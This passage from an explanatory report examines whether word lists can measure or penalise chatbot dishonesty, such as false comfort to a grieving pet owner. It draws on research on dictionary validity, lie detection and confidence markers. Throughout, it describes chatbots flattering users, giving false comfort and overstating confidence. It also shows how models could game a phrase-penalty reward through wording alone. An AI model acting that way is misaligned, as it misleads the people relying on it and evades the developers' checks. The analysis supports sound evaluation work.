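estimate = dishonest share in the sample + w · (flag rate in all replies − flag rate in the sample)

Setting the weight w to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the list. The best weight for this sample is about 0.2, which gives an estimate of 18.9 per cent with a margin of 3.7 points. That margin is about a tenth of a point narrower than the one from the hand labels alone.

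A more accurate list would help much more. If it caught 90 per cent of dishonest replies and flagged only 5 per cent of honest ones, the original method would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points when a fifth of replies are dishonest. Matching that with hand labels alone would take about 960 labels instead of 400. With a weak detector, nearly all the precision comes from the hand labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of automatic text labelling by language models, similarly found that a moderate random sample of human labels did well without any automatic labels. It also found that correction methods reduced false findings but could greatly increase the risk of missing real effects.

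Developers may also want to compare groups, for instance to learn whether bereaved users receive more false comfort than other users. A list whose errors differ between the groups can create a difference that does not exist. In a simulation by Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, labels that were 90 per cent accurate produced 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40 per cent of the time. Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, replaces each document's automatic label with

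ĝ + (R/π) · (Y − ĝ)

where ĝ is the predicted label, Y is the expert's label, R is 1 if an expert read the document and 0 if not, and π is the probability of choosing that document for an expert to read. If experts read 100 of 10,000 documents at random, π is 0.01, so each error they find counts a hundred times, standing in for the errors in documents nobody read. The corrected values can then go into an ordinary regression.

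Replies need not all have the same probability of being selected for human review. A developer could have people read one in ten flagged replies and one in fifty unflagged ones, provided that the calculation uses those rates. But every reply must have some chance of selection. If people read only flagged replies, they will never find an unflagged one such as "Nothing you did could have changed this".

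Unequal sampling is especially useful when the fault is rare. If one reply in a thousand contains false comfort, a random sample of 400 will contain no examples about two-thirds of the time. Pinterest faces the same difficulty in measuring how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run there daily for over a year. A risk score makes suspicious items more likely to enter the sample but never determines their label. A language model that has been checked against human reviewers labels the items, and the estimate weights each item to correct for the uneven sampling. A phrase list could replace the risk score, making suspect replies more likely to be sampled without deciding which ones are dishonest.

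An older correction needs only the list's error rates. If θ is the true share of dishonest replies, the flag rate is p = t·θ + f·(1 − θ). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation to obtain the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

For the original replies to Colin, this is (0.36 − 0.3)/(0.6 − 0.3), or 20 per cent, which is correct. The denominator is the gap between the true and false positive rates, which also determines whether a phrase penalty reduces dishonesty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this gap is small. Even with a gap of about 0.3, small errors in the rates matter. The rates from the 400 labelled replies give an estimate of 24.9 per cent, while prediction-powered inference gives 20.5 per cent from the same data.

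A phrase penalty changes the list's error rates, so the developer has to label a new sample after each round of training to measure them again. After the penalty with a factor of 0.1, the list flagged 5.3 per cent of replies to Colin. Putting that figure into the formula with the old rates gives a dishonest share of minus 82 per cent.

A count of zero is no more reliable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check that reported no defects in a set of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen formula could not correct for the missed defects, because it returns zero or less whenever the flag rate is zero. Under an unlimited phrase penalty, a developer likewise sees no flagged replies, even though one in eight replies to Colin is still dishonest.

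These corrections all apply to averages over many replies. They can show that a list overstates dishonesty by 15.5 points, but not which flagged replies are honest. Training needs a score for each reply, so a list can support a sound estimate of the average and still be a bad reward.

The corrections also assume that the readers' labels are correct. Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, show in simulations that neither a correction nor a more accurate model removes the bias from an incomplete definition. In their main example, researchers count protests in news reports, and the total depends on whether the definition includes violent ones. Labels for the replies to Colin similarly depend on what readers are asked to mark. A reader asked only to mark dishonest replies might accept "It wasn't your fault", reasoning that Colin couldn't have known what the vomiting meant,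 while one asked whether the reply misleads him about the effect of the delay would mark it. If the developer wants to know how often the model misleads people like Colin, the vaguer instruction will give the wrong answer no matter how many replies people read.

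## Do word lists measure what they are named for?

A developer who counts "it wasn't your fault" and calls the result a false-comfort score assumes that high-scoring replies tend to contain false comfort. Social scientists make a similar assumption when they call a word count "anger" or "optimism". Both are assumptions about construct validity, the degree to which a measure tracks what it is named for.

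Nguyen and colleagues use a distinction from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier to explain where a measure can go wrong. Researchers start with a broad concept that people understand in many ways, choose one definition for their study, and then devise a procedure for scoring texts. The definition of false comfort refers to the facts of the case, but a procedure that counts listed phrases does not take those facts into account.

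Comparing a word list with a definition of what it is meant to measure catches some mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study of hate speech on Reddit in which software found the words that distinguished two banned forums from similar forums that stayed open. The researchers then removed words that didn't fit a legal definition of hate speech, including the forums' own names. They also removed "IQ" and "welfare", which were common in hateful posts but had many other uses. But a list can look sensible and still give bad scores, so researchers also test the scores.

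### Agreement with careful readers

The most common test is to have people read a sample of texts and see whether the list gives the same answers. Simple percentages can make a useless list look respectable. If 43 per cent of headlines are neutral, a program that calls every headline neutral is right 43 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore often use Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

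Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80 for reliable data and at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues (2020), in *What’s the Tone?*, applied this test to Dutch economic news from the first half of 2015. They expected the subject to suit automated methods, because nearly everyone regards rising unemployment as bad and rising incomes as good. Twenty-two student assistants coded the tone of 4,640 headlines and 1,426 full articles. The researchers then scored the same texts with five off-the-shelf tools:

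- the Dutch translation of LIWC
- SentiStrength, built for short social-media posts
- Pattern, built from 14,000 online book reviews
- Polyglot, which derives its word scores from links between words in a large database
- DANEW, a list of 4,300 words that students had rated one at a time, without any context

They also tried a list of 65 Dutch words for hope and fear that two researchers had compiled for economic news, and a list containing only the word "recession".

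| Method | Alpha, headlines | Alpha, full texts | Weekly correlation with coders, full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders with each other | 0.80 | 0.69 | – |
| LIWC | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Polyglot | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| DANEW | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| SentiStrength | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Pattern | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 65 hope and fear words | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| "Recession" | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
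| Average of four tools | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

No tool came near the threshold for even tentative conclusions, and larger vocabularies did not reliably help. On full articles, the 65-word list did about as well as Polyglot and better than three tools with far more words. On headlines it did badly because it seldom found a match. "Recession" appeared in only six headlines, and coders had marked two of those as negative.

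Coders judged 1,524 of the headlines, or 33 per cent, to be negative. LIWC flagged 471 headlines as negative, and coders agreed with 62 per cent of those labels. Using LIWC as a training signal with an unlimited phrase penalty would be equivalent to deleting every headline it flagged, and 30 per cent of the remaining headlines would still be negative. Polyglot flagged more than twice as many headlines. Deleting those would lower the negative share to 28 per cent, but would also remove about 600 headlines that weren't negative.

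The coders and the tools agreed poorly partly because they measured different things, as Boukes and colleagues acknowledge. The coders judged what each text implied about the economy, whereas the tools scored every positive or negative word, including words about other subjects. A phrase penalty has the same weakness. The developer wants to know whether a reply misleads Colin about the two-day delay, but the list penalises a phrase wherever it appears and whatever it refers to.

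The last column of the table partly supports the argument of LIWC's makers that errors average out. On full articles, LIWC's correlation with the coders rose from 0.37 for single articles to 0.59 for weekly averages, and the 65-word list's rose from 0.26 to 0.63. The weekly figures are imprecise because there were only 22 weeks, and averaging did not improve the correlations for Pattern or DANEW. The better lists might be good enough for a researcher tracking the mood of the press over several years. A training reward scores each reply separately, so it doesn't benefit from averaging.

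A follow-up study, *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (Van Atteveldt, Van der Velden and Boukes, 2021), compared a wider range of methods on Dutch economic headlines: trained coders, paid crowd workers, many dictionaries and several kinds of machine learning. Its published dataset, *ecosent*, has 6,322 headlines coded as negative, neutral or positive, with some set aside as a test set. Trained coders and crowd workers did best. Machine learning, especially deep learning, came next and clearly beat the dictionaries, none of which came close to acceptable validity.

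Researchers have found similar problems outside Dutch economic news. *Detecting Sentiment toward Emerging Infectious Diseases on Social Media* (2022) reports substantial inconsistency between dictionary scores and manual coding of tweets about Ebola. Van Hee, De Clercq and Hoste (2021) had people annotate 1,735 Flemish news articles for implicit sentiment, the feeling that an event evokes even when the text contains no emotional language. The annotators agreed well with each other, but word lists proved insufficient. False comfort can also be implicit. If a chatbot answers Colin's question about the delay by describing how aggressive some intestinal conditions are, he may conclude that nothing could have saved his dog, even though the reply contains no consoling phrases.

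The low scores above mean that a model developer has to test a list on the model's own replies rather than trust the list's reputation. They don't prove that every list fails everywhere, since the developers of some dictionaries have reported very strong agreement with human judgement on the kind of text they built them for.

### Agreement between lists

Two lists that measure positive emotion should give high scores to the same texts. Researchers call this agreement convergent validity. In the Dutch study, the tools agreed with each other about as poorly as they agreed with people. The highest alpha between any two of them was 0.36, and SentiStrength and Pattern gave almost unrelated scores.

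Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021), in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using ‘off-the-shelf’ dictionaries*, ran the same test on a much larger scale. They scored all 2,246,177 articles that the *New York Times* published between June 1980 and January 2006, giving each one 37 scores from eight families of dictionaries. The median correlation was 0.067 between pairs of positive sentiment scores and 0.096 between pairs of negative sentiment scores.

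Some of the high correlations were just as worrying. The General Inquirer's positive and negative scores had a correlation of 0.85, so articles that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. This happened because Chan and colleagues had used raw counts for this dictionary and several others, and a long article contains more words of every kind. When they extracted the single factor that best accounted for the variation in all 37 scores, its correlation with article length was −0.933. A researcher who took that factor for the underlying sentiment of the news would have been measuring article length.

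The choice of scores made these results worse. Ten of the 37 came from a dictionary of moral language that was never intended to measure sentiment, although other researchers have used it that way. Dividing by word count would also have removed much of the effect of length, but phrase penalties typically use raw counts too. Suppose a listed phrase appears once in every 500 words, whether or not the reply is honest. With λ at 0.5, a 100-word reply loses an average of 0.1 points and a 400-word reply loses 0.4, so a penalty meant to target flattery also rewards brevity. Dividing the count by the reply's length creates the opposite problem, because a model could then reduce the penalty for a listed phrase by writing a longer reply.

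Chan and colleagues then showed how much a finding can depend on the list. They asked whether unusually positive or negative news tends to come before unusually high or low approval ratings for the US president. Their Granger causality test checks whether past news scores improve a forecast of approval based on past approval alone. They ran the test once for each of the 37 scores, using the same articles, polls and method each time.

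Nine scores were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and 28 were not. Chance alone would produce about two significant results on average. LIWC's count of positive emotion words was among the nine, but its count of negative emotion words was far from significant. So a researcher could have reported either that news sentiment predicts approval or that it doesn't, depending on which reputable dictionary they used.

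Article length alone also "predicted" approval. Six of the nine scores had not been adjusted for length, and after adjustment only one of them, a count of words for harm, was still significant. Chan and colleagues found that its entries were mostly nouns and verbs about war and conflict, such as "attack", so the score probably measured how much conflict was in the news. Earlier research had found that Americans rally round their president during conflicts. The statistical result may therefore be real, but the name "sentiment" would have led a researcher to the wrong explanation.

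A list of flattering phrases could mislead a developer in the same way. "You're absolutely right" is more likely to appear when users correct the model than when they ask for a recipe. If the model uses such phrases more often after an update, it may have become more sycophantic, or users may simply be correcting it more often. Two flattery lists could both show the rise in either case, so their agreement would not settle which explanation is right.

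### Dictionaries against language models

Recent studies have compared dictionaries with models that process whole sentences. For *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026), Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues paid 444 people to rate the tone of 588 financial news articles, with three people rating each. The researchers then scored the articles with two dictionary methods and with FinBERT, a language model trained to classify financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

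In one of their comparisons, the researchers sorted articles into three classes, and their choice of cut-offs explains most of the gap between FinBERT and the two dictionaries. FinBERT's scores reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.69, while both dictionaries got 0.19. (Macro-F1 combines precision with the share of each class that a method finds, then averages over the classes, so that 1 is perfect.) The researchers called an article positive if its score was above 0.33, negative if it was below −0.33, and neutral otherwise. FinBERT's scores ranged from −1 to 1, but one dictionary's scores ranged only from −0.18 to 0.25 across all 143,755 articles in the full collection, so it would have labelled every article neutral.

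The correlations with readers' ratings, which need no cut-offs, were about 0.75 for FinBERT and 0.70 for the dictionaries, a much smaller gap than the class scores suggest. The dictionaries also did much better here than in the Dutch study, perhaps because Mavillonio and colleagues told their raters to ignore the economic substance and judge the tone of the language, which is close to what a dictionary counts.

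Dictionaries classify the sentiment of individual sentences much less accurately than language models do. Bisharat and Hean (2026) tested both in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, using 2,264 sentences from financial news that every expert annotator had labelled the same way. Three dictionaries classified between 54 and 64 per cent of them correctly. About 61 per cent of the sentences were neutral, so two of the three did worse than labelling every sentence neutral would have. Qwen 2.5, a small open model with no special training for the task, got 92.1 per cent right, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 93.6 per cent. The experts' agreement means these were easy cases, but the dictionaries and the models were tested on the same sentences.

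Bisharat and Hean also tested the scores against events outside the text. They collected 221 earnings announcements from 15 large American companies and checked whether the tone of each press release was related to how far earnings had beaten or missed analysts' forecasts, and to how the share price moved the next day. Several scores were related to the earnings surprise. None was significantly related to the next day's return, not even those from models that matched the expert labels almost perfectly.

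The better models may still have read the press releases correctly. The test is hard to pass because investors also see the figures, and a share price may not respond to tone at all. But the result shows that a method can agree with readers about what a text expresses and still reveal little about a fact outside the text, such as how a share price moved or whether Colin's dog could have been saved.

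### Emotion words and how people feel

Researchers can check more directly whether an emotion word list measures emotion by asking people how they feel. Macanovic, a sociologist at Utrecht University, points out that inferring internal states from text assumes that observers can deduce those states from cues in what people say or write. If that holds for emotion words, someone who uses more sad words than usual should also report feeling worse than usual.

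Sun, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, tested whether emotion scores from LIWC, a keyword lexicon, match the emotions people report in everyday life. For a week, 185 people wore a device that recorded snatches of their conversation, and four times a day they reported their positive and negative emotions. The researchers matched the recordings to the reports, which gave 1,579 observations, and compared each person's words at different times. LIWC's emotion scores had no significant relationship with the emotions people reported.

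Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) compared Facebook posts with users' own reports of how they felt. In two studies, they found no evidence that the number of emotion words in the posts predicted those feelings. However, readers' ratings of how emotional the posts were did predict how the users felt. The posts therefore carried information about users' feelings that counting emotion words missed.

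Counts of emotion words can be a fair measure of how emotional a text sounds, but problems arise when researchers treat them as a measure of the writer's state of mind. The same problem applies to honesty, which depends partly on what the speaker has grounds to believe. Researchers who study lying have tried to infer that from word counts too.

### Word patterns in lies

For *Lying Words*, Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues (2003) asked people to lie, so they knew which statements were false. Most studies of honesty lack this advantage. People in the five samples gave true and false accounts of their views on abortion, described their feelings about friends, or denied a mock theft. The researchers then used LIWC to look for word categories that distinguished the lies from the true statements.

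Liars used fewer words such as "I" and "me", referred to other people less often, and used more negative emotion words. They also used fewer words such as "but", "except" and "without", which distinguish what is part of a story from what isn't. The researchers think this is because liars distance themselves from what they say, may feel guilty or tense, and have less mental capacity to make a story complex while inventing it. Using these patterns, the program correctly classified 67 per cent of statements when the topic stayed the same and 61 per cent overall, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

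That result is real, but it is a weak basis for a reward. Suppose one reply in five is dishonest, and a detector catches 61 per cent of dishonest replies but wrongly flags 39 per cent of honest ones. Only 28 per cent of the replies it flags would be dishonest. An unlimited penalty on flagged replies would cut the dishonest share from 20 to about 14 per cent, but it would also suppress 43 per cent of all replies, most of them honest.

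Later research suggests that even this is optimistic. *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch et al., 2015) combined 44 studies in which software had counted possible signs of deception, 79 in all. Several expected patterns held up, with liars expressing more negative emotion, distancing themselves more from events, and using fewer words for what they had seen, heard or felt. But the overall effect was small, and it varied with the kind of event, the liar's motivation and how much the liar interacted with others.

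A "small" difference is conventionally about a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve and lies score that much higher on average, a threshold that flags 10 per cent of honest statements will catch only 14 per cent of lies. If 20 per cent of replies were dishonest, removing every flagged reply would reduce that share to 19.3 per cent.

These cues may also not carry over to a chatbot, because they depend on what lying does to people, such as the strain of keeping a story straight or the wish to distance oneself from it. How often a chatbot writes "I" depends heavily on the style its developers trained into it. A reward built from the findings of Newman and colleagues would give higher scores to replies with more "I" and "but" and fewer negative emotion words. A model could score well by telling Colin, "I know this hurts, but I can promise you the delay made no difference."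 It might also learn to avoid words such as "grief" and "sad", even though they would belong in an honest reply to Colin.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss honest mistakes. If a chatbot misreads the vet's report and tells Colin that his dog had an untreatable cancer, it might not be deceiving him, but he would be as misinformed as if it had lied.

### The language of belief and the language of evidence

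Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2023), in *From Alternative Conceptions of Honesty to Alternative Facts in Communications by US Politicians*, built two word lists that come closer to honesty itself. The belief-speaking list is based on the idea that an honest speaker says what they sincerely believe, whether or not the evidence supports it. The fact-speaking list is based on the idea that an honest speaker says what the evidence supports. The researchers measured how close in meaning the tweets of members of the US Congress from 2011 to 2022 were to each list.

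They then compared the language with the quality of the websites that the tweets linked to, as rated by the company NewsGuard on a 100-point scale. Among Republicans, a 10 per cent increase in belief-speaking went with a drop of 12.8 points in source quality, but there was no such relationship among Democrats. More fact-speaking went with better sources in both parties.

This is better evidence of validity than most lists have, because the scores relate to an independent rating in the direction their names suggest. But the difference between the parties shows that the same language can go with poor sources in one group of speakers and not in another. A developer who penalised belief-speaking because of the Republican result would also penalise it in Democrats' tweets, where it doesn't go with poor sources. The independent rating also applies to websites rather than tweets, so a tweet can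 link to an excellent newspaper and still misstate the article.

Neither list could serve as a test of truth, as two possible replies to Colin show. "The evidence in the report confirms that the delay made no difference" is false but uses the language of evidence, while the true reply, "I think an earlier operation would have saved him", uses the language of belief. The lists measure which idea of honesty a speaker appeals to, and a speaker can appeal to either while saying something false.

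The limitation applies to any score that depends only on a reply's wording. Suppose that of every 100 people who receive the exact reply "It wasn't your fault", 70 are in Ruth's position and 30 in Colin's. Calling the reply honest every time would be right in 70 cases, and no method that uses only those words could do better. A longer list would not help, nor would a more sophisticated model given only the reply. To do better, a detector needs information about the case, such as the vet's report.

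### A model's words of confidence

Words such as "probably" and "I'm certain" may seem more promising because they express how likely a statement is to be true. If a model used them consistently, readers could at least use a list of such words to identify which answers to doubt. Hauch and colleagues found that liars did not sound less certain than people telling the truth, which is discouraging. But researchers can easily test a chatbot's expressions of confidence by asking it thousands of questions with known answers.

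In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured what they call marker confidence, the share of answers that are correct when a model uses a particular expression. If a model says "probably" in 200 answers and 150 of those are right, its marker confidence for "probably" is 75 per cent. They then checked whether these figures stayed the same, using open and proprietary models and several sets of questions.

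The figures held up well within one set of questions, so a developer could measure what "probably" meant on half of the questions and rely on that value for the other half. They were inconsistent across different sets. In an invented example, "probably" might mean 90 per cent on general knowledge and 55 per cent on medicine, and a user who had learned to trust the word on general knowledge would trust it too much on medicine. A fixed list that gave each expression one value would have the same problem.

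*MetaFaith* (2025) tested whether a model's words match its own uncertainty, rather than its accuracy. It measured uncertainty by how consistently the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. This test is closer to honesty, because a speaker who says "I'm certain" while in doubt misrepresents how sure they are, even if the answer is right. Models largely failed it. Ordinary prompts asking models to express uncertainty better helped only a little, and some existing methods for making stated confidence match accuracy made the problem worse. Prompts based on research into how people monitor their own thinking improved the match by up to 61 per cent.

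An expression of confidence can describe a model's state correctly and still mislead the user about the world. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is consistent, so "I'm certain" is a correct description of its state. Scoring explicit probabilities against known answers measures accuracy more directly than counting expressions of confidence does.

Within a given set of questions, hedges such as "probably" carry some information about which answers are more likely to be right, and penalising them can destroy that information. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It states 600 answers flatly and gets 540 of them right, or 90 per cent. It adds "probably" to the other 400 and gets 240 right, or 60 per cent. A developer who regards hedging as evasive then penalises "probably" until the model stops using it but gives the same answers as before. The model still gets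 780 questions right, but it now states all 1,000 answers flatly, and 22 per cent of its flat statements are wrong, compared with 10 per cent before.

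## How meaning changes with context, domain and time

A word like "probably" can signal different levels of accuracy on different sets of questions. The meaning of a phrase like "it wasn't your fault" also changes with the surrounding sentence, the field or community using it, and the period. Each kind of variation needs its own remedy. For instance, a rule for negation won't help with a word that has a special meaning in accounting.

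### The words around the phrase

Colin might ask a chatbot whether he did all he could for his dog, and it might reply, "It would not be honest to say you did everything you could, but you didn't know how ill he was." That reply contains a listed phrase but negates it. A reply can also quote a listed phrase without endorsing it, as in "Your sister told you it wasn't your fault, but the vet's report suggests that the delay mattered." A phrase penalty lowers the score of both replies, although both are honest.

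A program has even fewer clues to the meaning of a phrase when it is ironic. A user who wants a sarcastic reply to a boastful colleague may be delighted with "You're absolutely right, as always", which isn't flattery in that context.

Unlike some other effects of context, negation is marked by particular words. In their study of company reports, *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) don't count a word as positive if "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" appears within the three words before it, as in "did not benefit". They don't apply the rule to negative words, because companies seldom write phrases such as "not terrible earnings".

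With chatbot replies, this rule can wrongly apply the penalty or wrongly remove it. In the first reply to Colin, "not" is the fifth word before the listed phrase, which puts it outside the rule's window, so the penalty still applies. But if Colin asks "Was it my fault?" and the chatbot falsely comforts him with "No, it wasn't your fault", the rule counts "no" as a negation and removes the penalty. A wider window would fix the first error but cause more errors like the second.

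Sometimes, as with Ruth and Colin, the deciding context is outside the reply. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses pairs of conversations in which a user presses a claim that is true in one conversation and false in the other. The assistant gives the same answer in both, such as "Yes, that's right.", but only agreement with the false claim counts as sycophancy. In 29 per cent of the non-sycophantic training examples in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), the assistant agrees with a user who is right, so a detector that has only learned to recognise agreement gets those examples wrong.

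### What a word usually means in a field

Loughran and McDonald mainly studied the General Inquirer's list of negative words, often called the Harvard list, which finance researchers had borrowed from psychology and sociology. With plurals and other inflected forms added, the list had 4,187 words. They applied it to 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008, and calculated that 73.8 per cent of its matches came from words that are not usually negative in a financial report.

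Ordinary accounting terms caused much of the error. "Tax" made up 4.8 per cent of all matches and "costs" 4.6 per cent, and "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses" were nearly as common. "Board" usually meant a board of directors, and "vice" usually came from "vice-president". Of the 30 most frequent words on the list, 25 were misclassified in this way, and those 25 accounted for almost half of all matches.

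A word such as "tax", which appears in nearly every report, mostly adds noise. Words that identify an industry are more dangerous. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, "mine" accounted for more than a quarter of the negative matches. "Cancer" was common in the reports of drug companies and "crude" in those of oil companies. If mining shares fell because the price of gold had dropped, a researcher using the Harvard list might conclude that negative language had predicted the fall.

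To build a replacement, Loughran and McDonald listed every word in the reports, examined those that appeared in at least 5 per cent of the reports, and judged each by its most likely meaning in business. Their negative list has 2,337 words, including inflected forms. About half are also on the expanded Harvard list. The words they added include "felony", "litigation", "restated" and "misstatement".

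They then compared both lists with something outside the text, the return on a company's shares over the four days from the filing date, relative to the market. Returns showed no pattern when companies were sorted by their share of Harvard negative words, but with the new list, more negative reports were followed by lower returns. This test matters because the figure of 73.8 per cent rests on the researchers' own judgement of how businesses use words, and nobody labelled the passages. The new list suits the field better, but its correlation with returns was only −0.021, compared with −0.004 for the Harvard list, so readers can learn very little from it about any single company.

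A few common words dominate a plain count of the reports, where "loss" appeared 1.79 million times and "aggravates" ten times. The gap between the lists also narrowed when Loughran and McDonald gave less weight to repeated words and to words found in most reports, and the two lists then generally produced similar results. This weighting suits a researcher better than a model developer, because a phrase penalty usually targets the phrases a model uses most, and the weighting would give those the smallest penalties.

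Diction, a program researchers often used to assess the tone of business documents, had similar faults. Loughran and McDonald (2015), in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis*, estimate that about 83 per cent of its optimistic words and 70 per cent of its pessimistic words in a large sample of annual reports are likely to be misclassified. The optimistic words include "respect", "security", "power" and "authority". More than 45 per cent of the pessimistic matches were "not" and "no", so the "no" in "no losses" would make a company's report score as more pessimistic.

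People use chatbots in far more fields than finance. "It wasn't your fault" is a diagnosis when said to a programmer whose software failed during a server outage, but a statement about liability when said to a driver filling in an insurance claim. A developer could follow Loughran and McDonald's method and review the list separately for each subject. That would remove some errors, but it would not distinguish Ruth's case from Colin's, because they are asking the same kind of question in the same field.

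### How three words reversed a measure

LIWC's makers argue that errors average out over enough text. In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020) used more than a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 to score the language of 1,208 US counties. They compared the scores with 1.73 million responses to Gallup surveys of well-being.

Counties where people used more of LIWC's positive emotion words tended to be less satisfied with their lives, with a correlation of −0.21. The correlation was even more negative, at −0.27, for LabMT, a list of about 10,000 common words that raters had scored from sad to happy. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted both samples to match the population and when they compared counties only with others in the same state. LIWC's negative emotion words correlated with life satisfaction in the expected direction.

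Three words, "lol", "love" and "good", were largely responsible for LIWC's negative correlation with happiness. They made up about a quarter of the positive matches. People use "lol" to flirt, soften a remark or be sarcastic, as well as to show amusement. All three words were more common in counties with lower incomes and less happiness. Positive words with this misleading pattern were especially common in the South and Southeast, so the score partly measured regional and economic differences in how people write. When Jaidka and colleagues removed the three words, the correlation moved from −0.13 to 0.13.

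A small example with invented figures shows how so few words can reverse a ranking.

| Matches per 1,000 words | Happier county | Less happy county |
|---|---|---|
| "Lol", "love" and "good" | 6 | 12 |
| All other positive words | 30 | 27 |
| Total | 36 | 39 |

The other positive words rank the counties correctly. The three common words make up only 24 per cent of all the matches, but they differ by six between the counties while the rest differ by three, so they decide the order. The general rule is

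cov(A + B, W) = cov(A, W) + cov(B, W)

where A is the rate of the common words, B is the rate of the others, W is well-being, and cov is the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation. Common words usually vary more from place to place in absolute terms, so their covariance can outweigh that of hundreds of rarer words. Collecting more tweets would only measure the misleading total more precisely. Averaging removes random errors, but these errors followed income and region.

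Among 2,321 Facebook users who answered the same survey questions, LIWC's positive emotion score had a correlation of 0.04 with well-being, which is weak but in the expected direction. The county result therefore does not mean that happier people use fewer positive words.

Supervised methods, which learn from examples how much weight to give each feature, did much better. A model trained directly on county tweets and survey answers reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. It had the advantage of training on the same kind of data that Jaidka and colleagues tested it on, but a model that learned weights for LIWC's own 73 categories did nearly as well. The word counts therefore contained useful information about well-being, which the standard score lost by counting every positive word as one more sign of happiness. Some learned associations would surprise anyone compiling a list by hand. For example,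 mentions of "taxes" and "mortgages" go with higher well-being because they are signs of relative prosperity.

A list of flattering phrases can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's replies are dishonest, and the rarer phrases on the list appear in 10 per cent of dishonest replies and 5 per cent of honest ones. Suppose also that "you're absolutely right" appears in another 10 per cent of dishonest replies and another 30 per cent of honest ones, because most users who correct the model are right. The whole list then flags 20 per cent of dishonest replies and 35 per cent of honest ones, so an unlimited penalty raises the dishonest share from 20 to 23.5 per cent. Without that phrase on the list, the share would fall to 19.1 per cent.

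### Words that lose their force over time

Loughran and McDonald's finance word list suited its field when they built it, but it has become dated. In *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024) tracked the list's words through annual reports and financial news from 1997 to 2018. They also used transcripts of conference calls from 2003 to 2018, in which managers answer questions about their company's results.

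For each year and type of text, they trained a model called word2vec, which represents a word as a list of numbers, or vector, based on the words that appear near it. Words that keep similar company get similar vectors. The researchers then gave each negative word an intensity score:

intensity = cos(word, centre of the negative words) − cos(word, centre of the positive words)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A word with similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.4. If it later appears in more favourable contexts and the similarities become 0.6 and 0.4, its score drops to 0.2.

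Negative words in annual reports lost intensity compared with the same words in conference calls and news, but positive words did not. Between 1997 and 2018, the share of negative words in annual reports rose by 85 per cent, and the share of sentences that mixed positive and negative words roughly doubled. A simple count of negative words would therefore make the later reports look gloomier, even though those words increasingly appeared alongside positive ones.

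Zheng and colleagues suggest more than one cause. A 2002 law required companies to disclose more about their risks and internal weaknesses, and some managers may have changed their wording after the finance list appeared. The score measures a word's surroundings more than its dictionary meaning, since "loss" still means a loss when it appears next to "improved". But the change made the list less useful. In reports filed before 2008, a higher proportion of negative words was associated with lower stock returns after filing. Over the full period to 2018, that relationship was no longer statistically significant. The third of the list with the highest intensity in each year was still related to returns, but only at the 10 per cent significance level.

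Some measures age more slowly. Jaidka and colleagues found only a small loss of accuracy when they applied models built on tweets from 2012 and 2013 to tweets from 2015 and 2016. Chatbot language could change much faster, because one company can alter the style of millions of conversations with a single update. If a new model opens every correction with "you're absolutely right" as a courtesy, the phrase becomes a weaker sign of flattery than it was in the previous model.

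### New users, languages and models

A list can also lose its value when the users change but the replies don't. In the earlier example, 70 of every 100 people who were told "It wasn't your fault" were in Ruth's position. Suppose an emergency veterinary clinic adopts the chatbot, and only 30 of every 100 clients told this are in her position, because more of them waited too long. The share of flagged replies that give false comfort rises from 30 to 70 per cent, with the same list and the same model. A penalty that seemed too harsh for the first group may now seem too lenient.

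An English keyword list has no direct effect on replies in other languages, and translating it word for word leaves gaps. The usual German way to tell a friend that something wasn't their fault is "du konntest nichts dafür", which contains no word for "fault". The polite form, "Sie konnten nichts dafür", needs its own entry.

Characteristic phrases also differ between models. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) compares two-word phrases across 145,090 texts to find those that distinguish each model from the others. GLM-4-32B's included "resonates deeply", "beautifully captures" and "aligns perfectly", while Gemma-4-31B's included "stop trying" and "just fancy". A list of flattering phrases compiled from GLM's replies would find few matches in Gemma's. The distinctive phrases also partly reflect subject matter, as with gpt-oss-20b's "merkle root", a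 term from cryptography.

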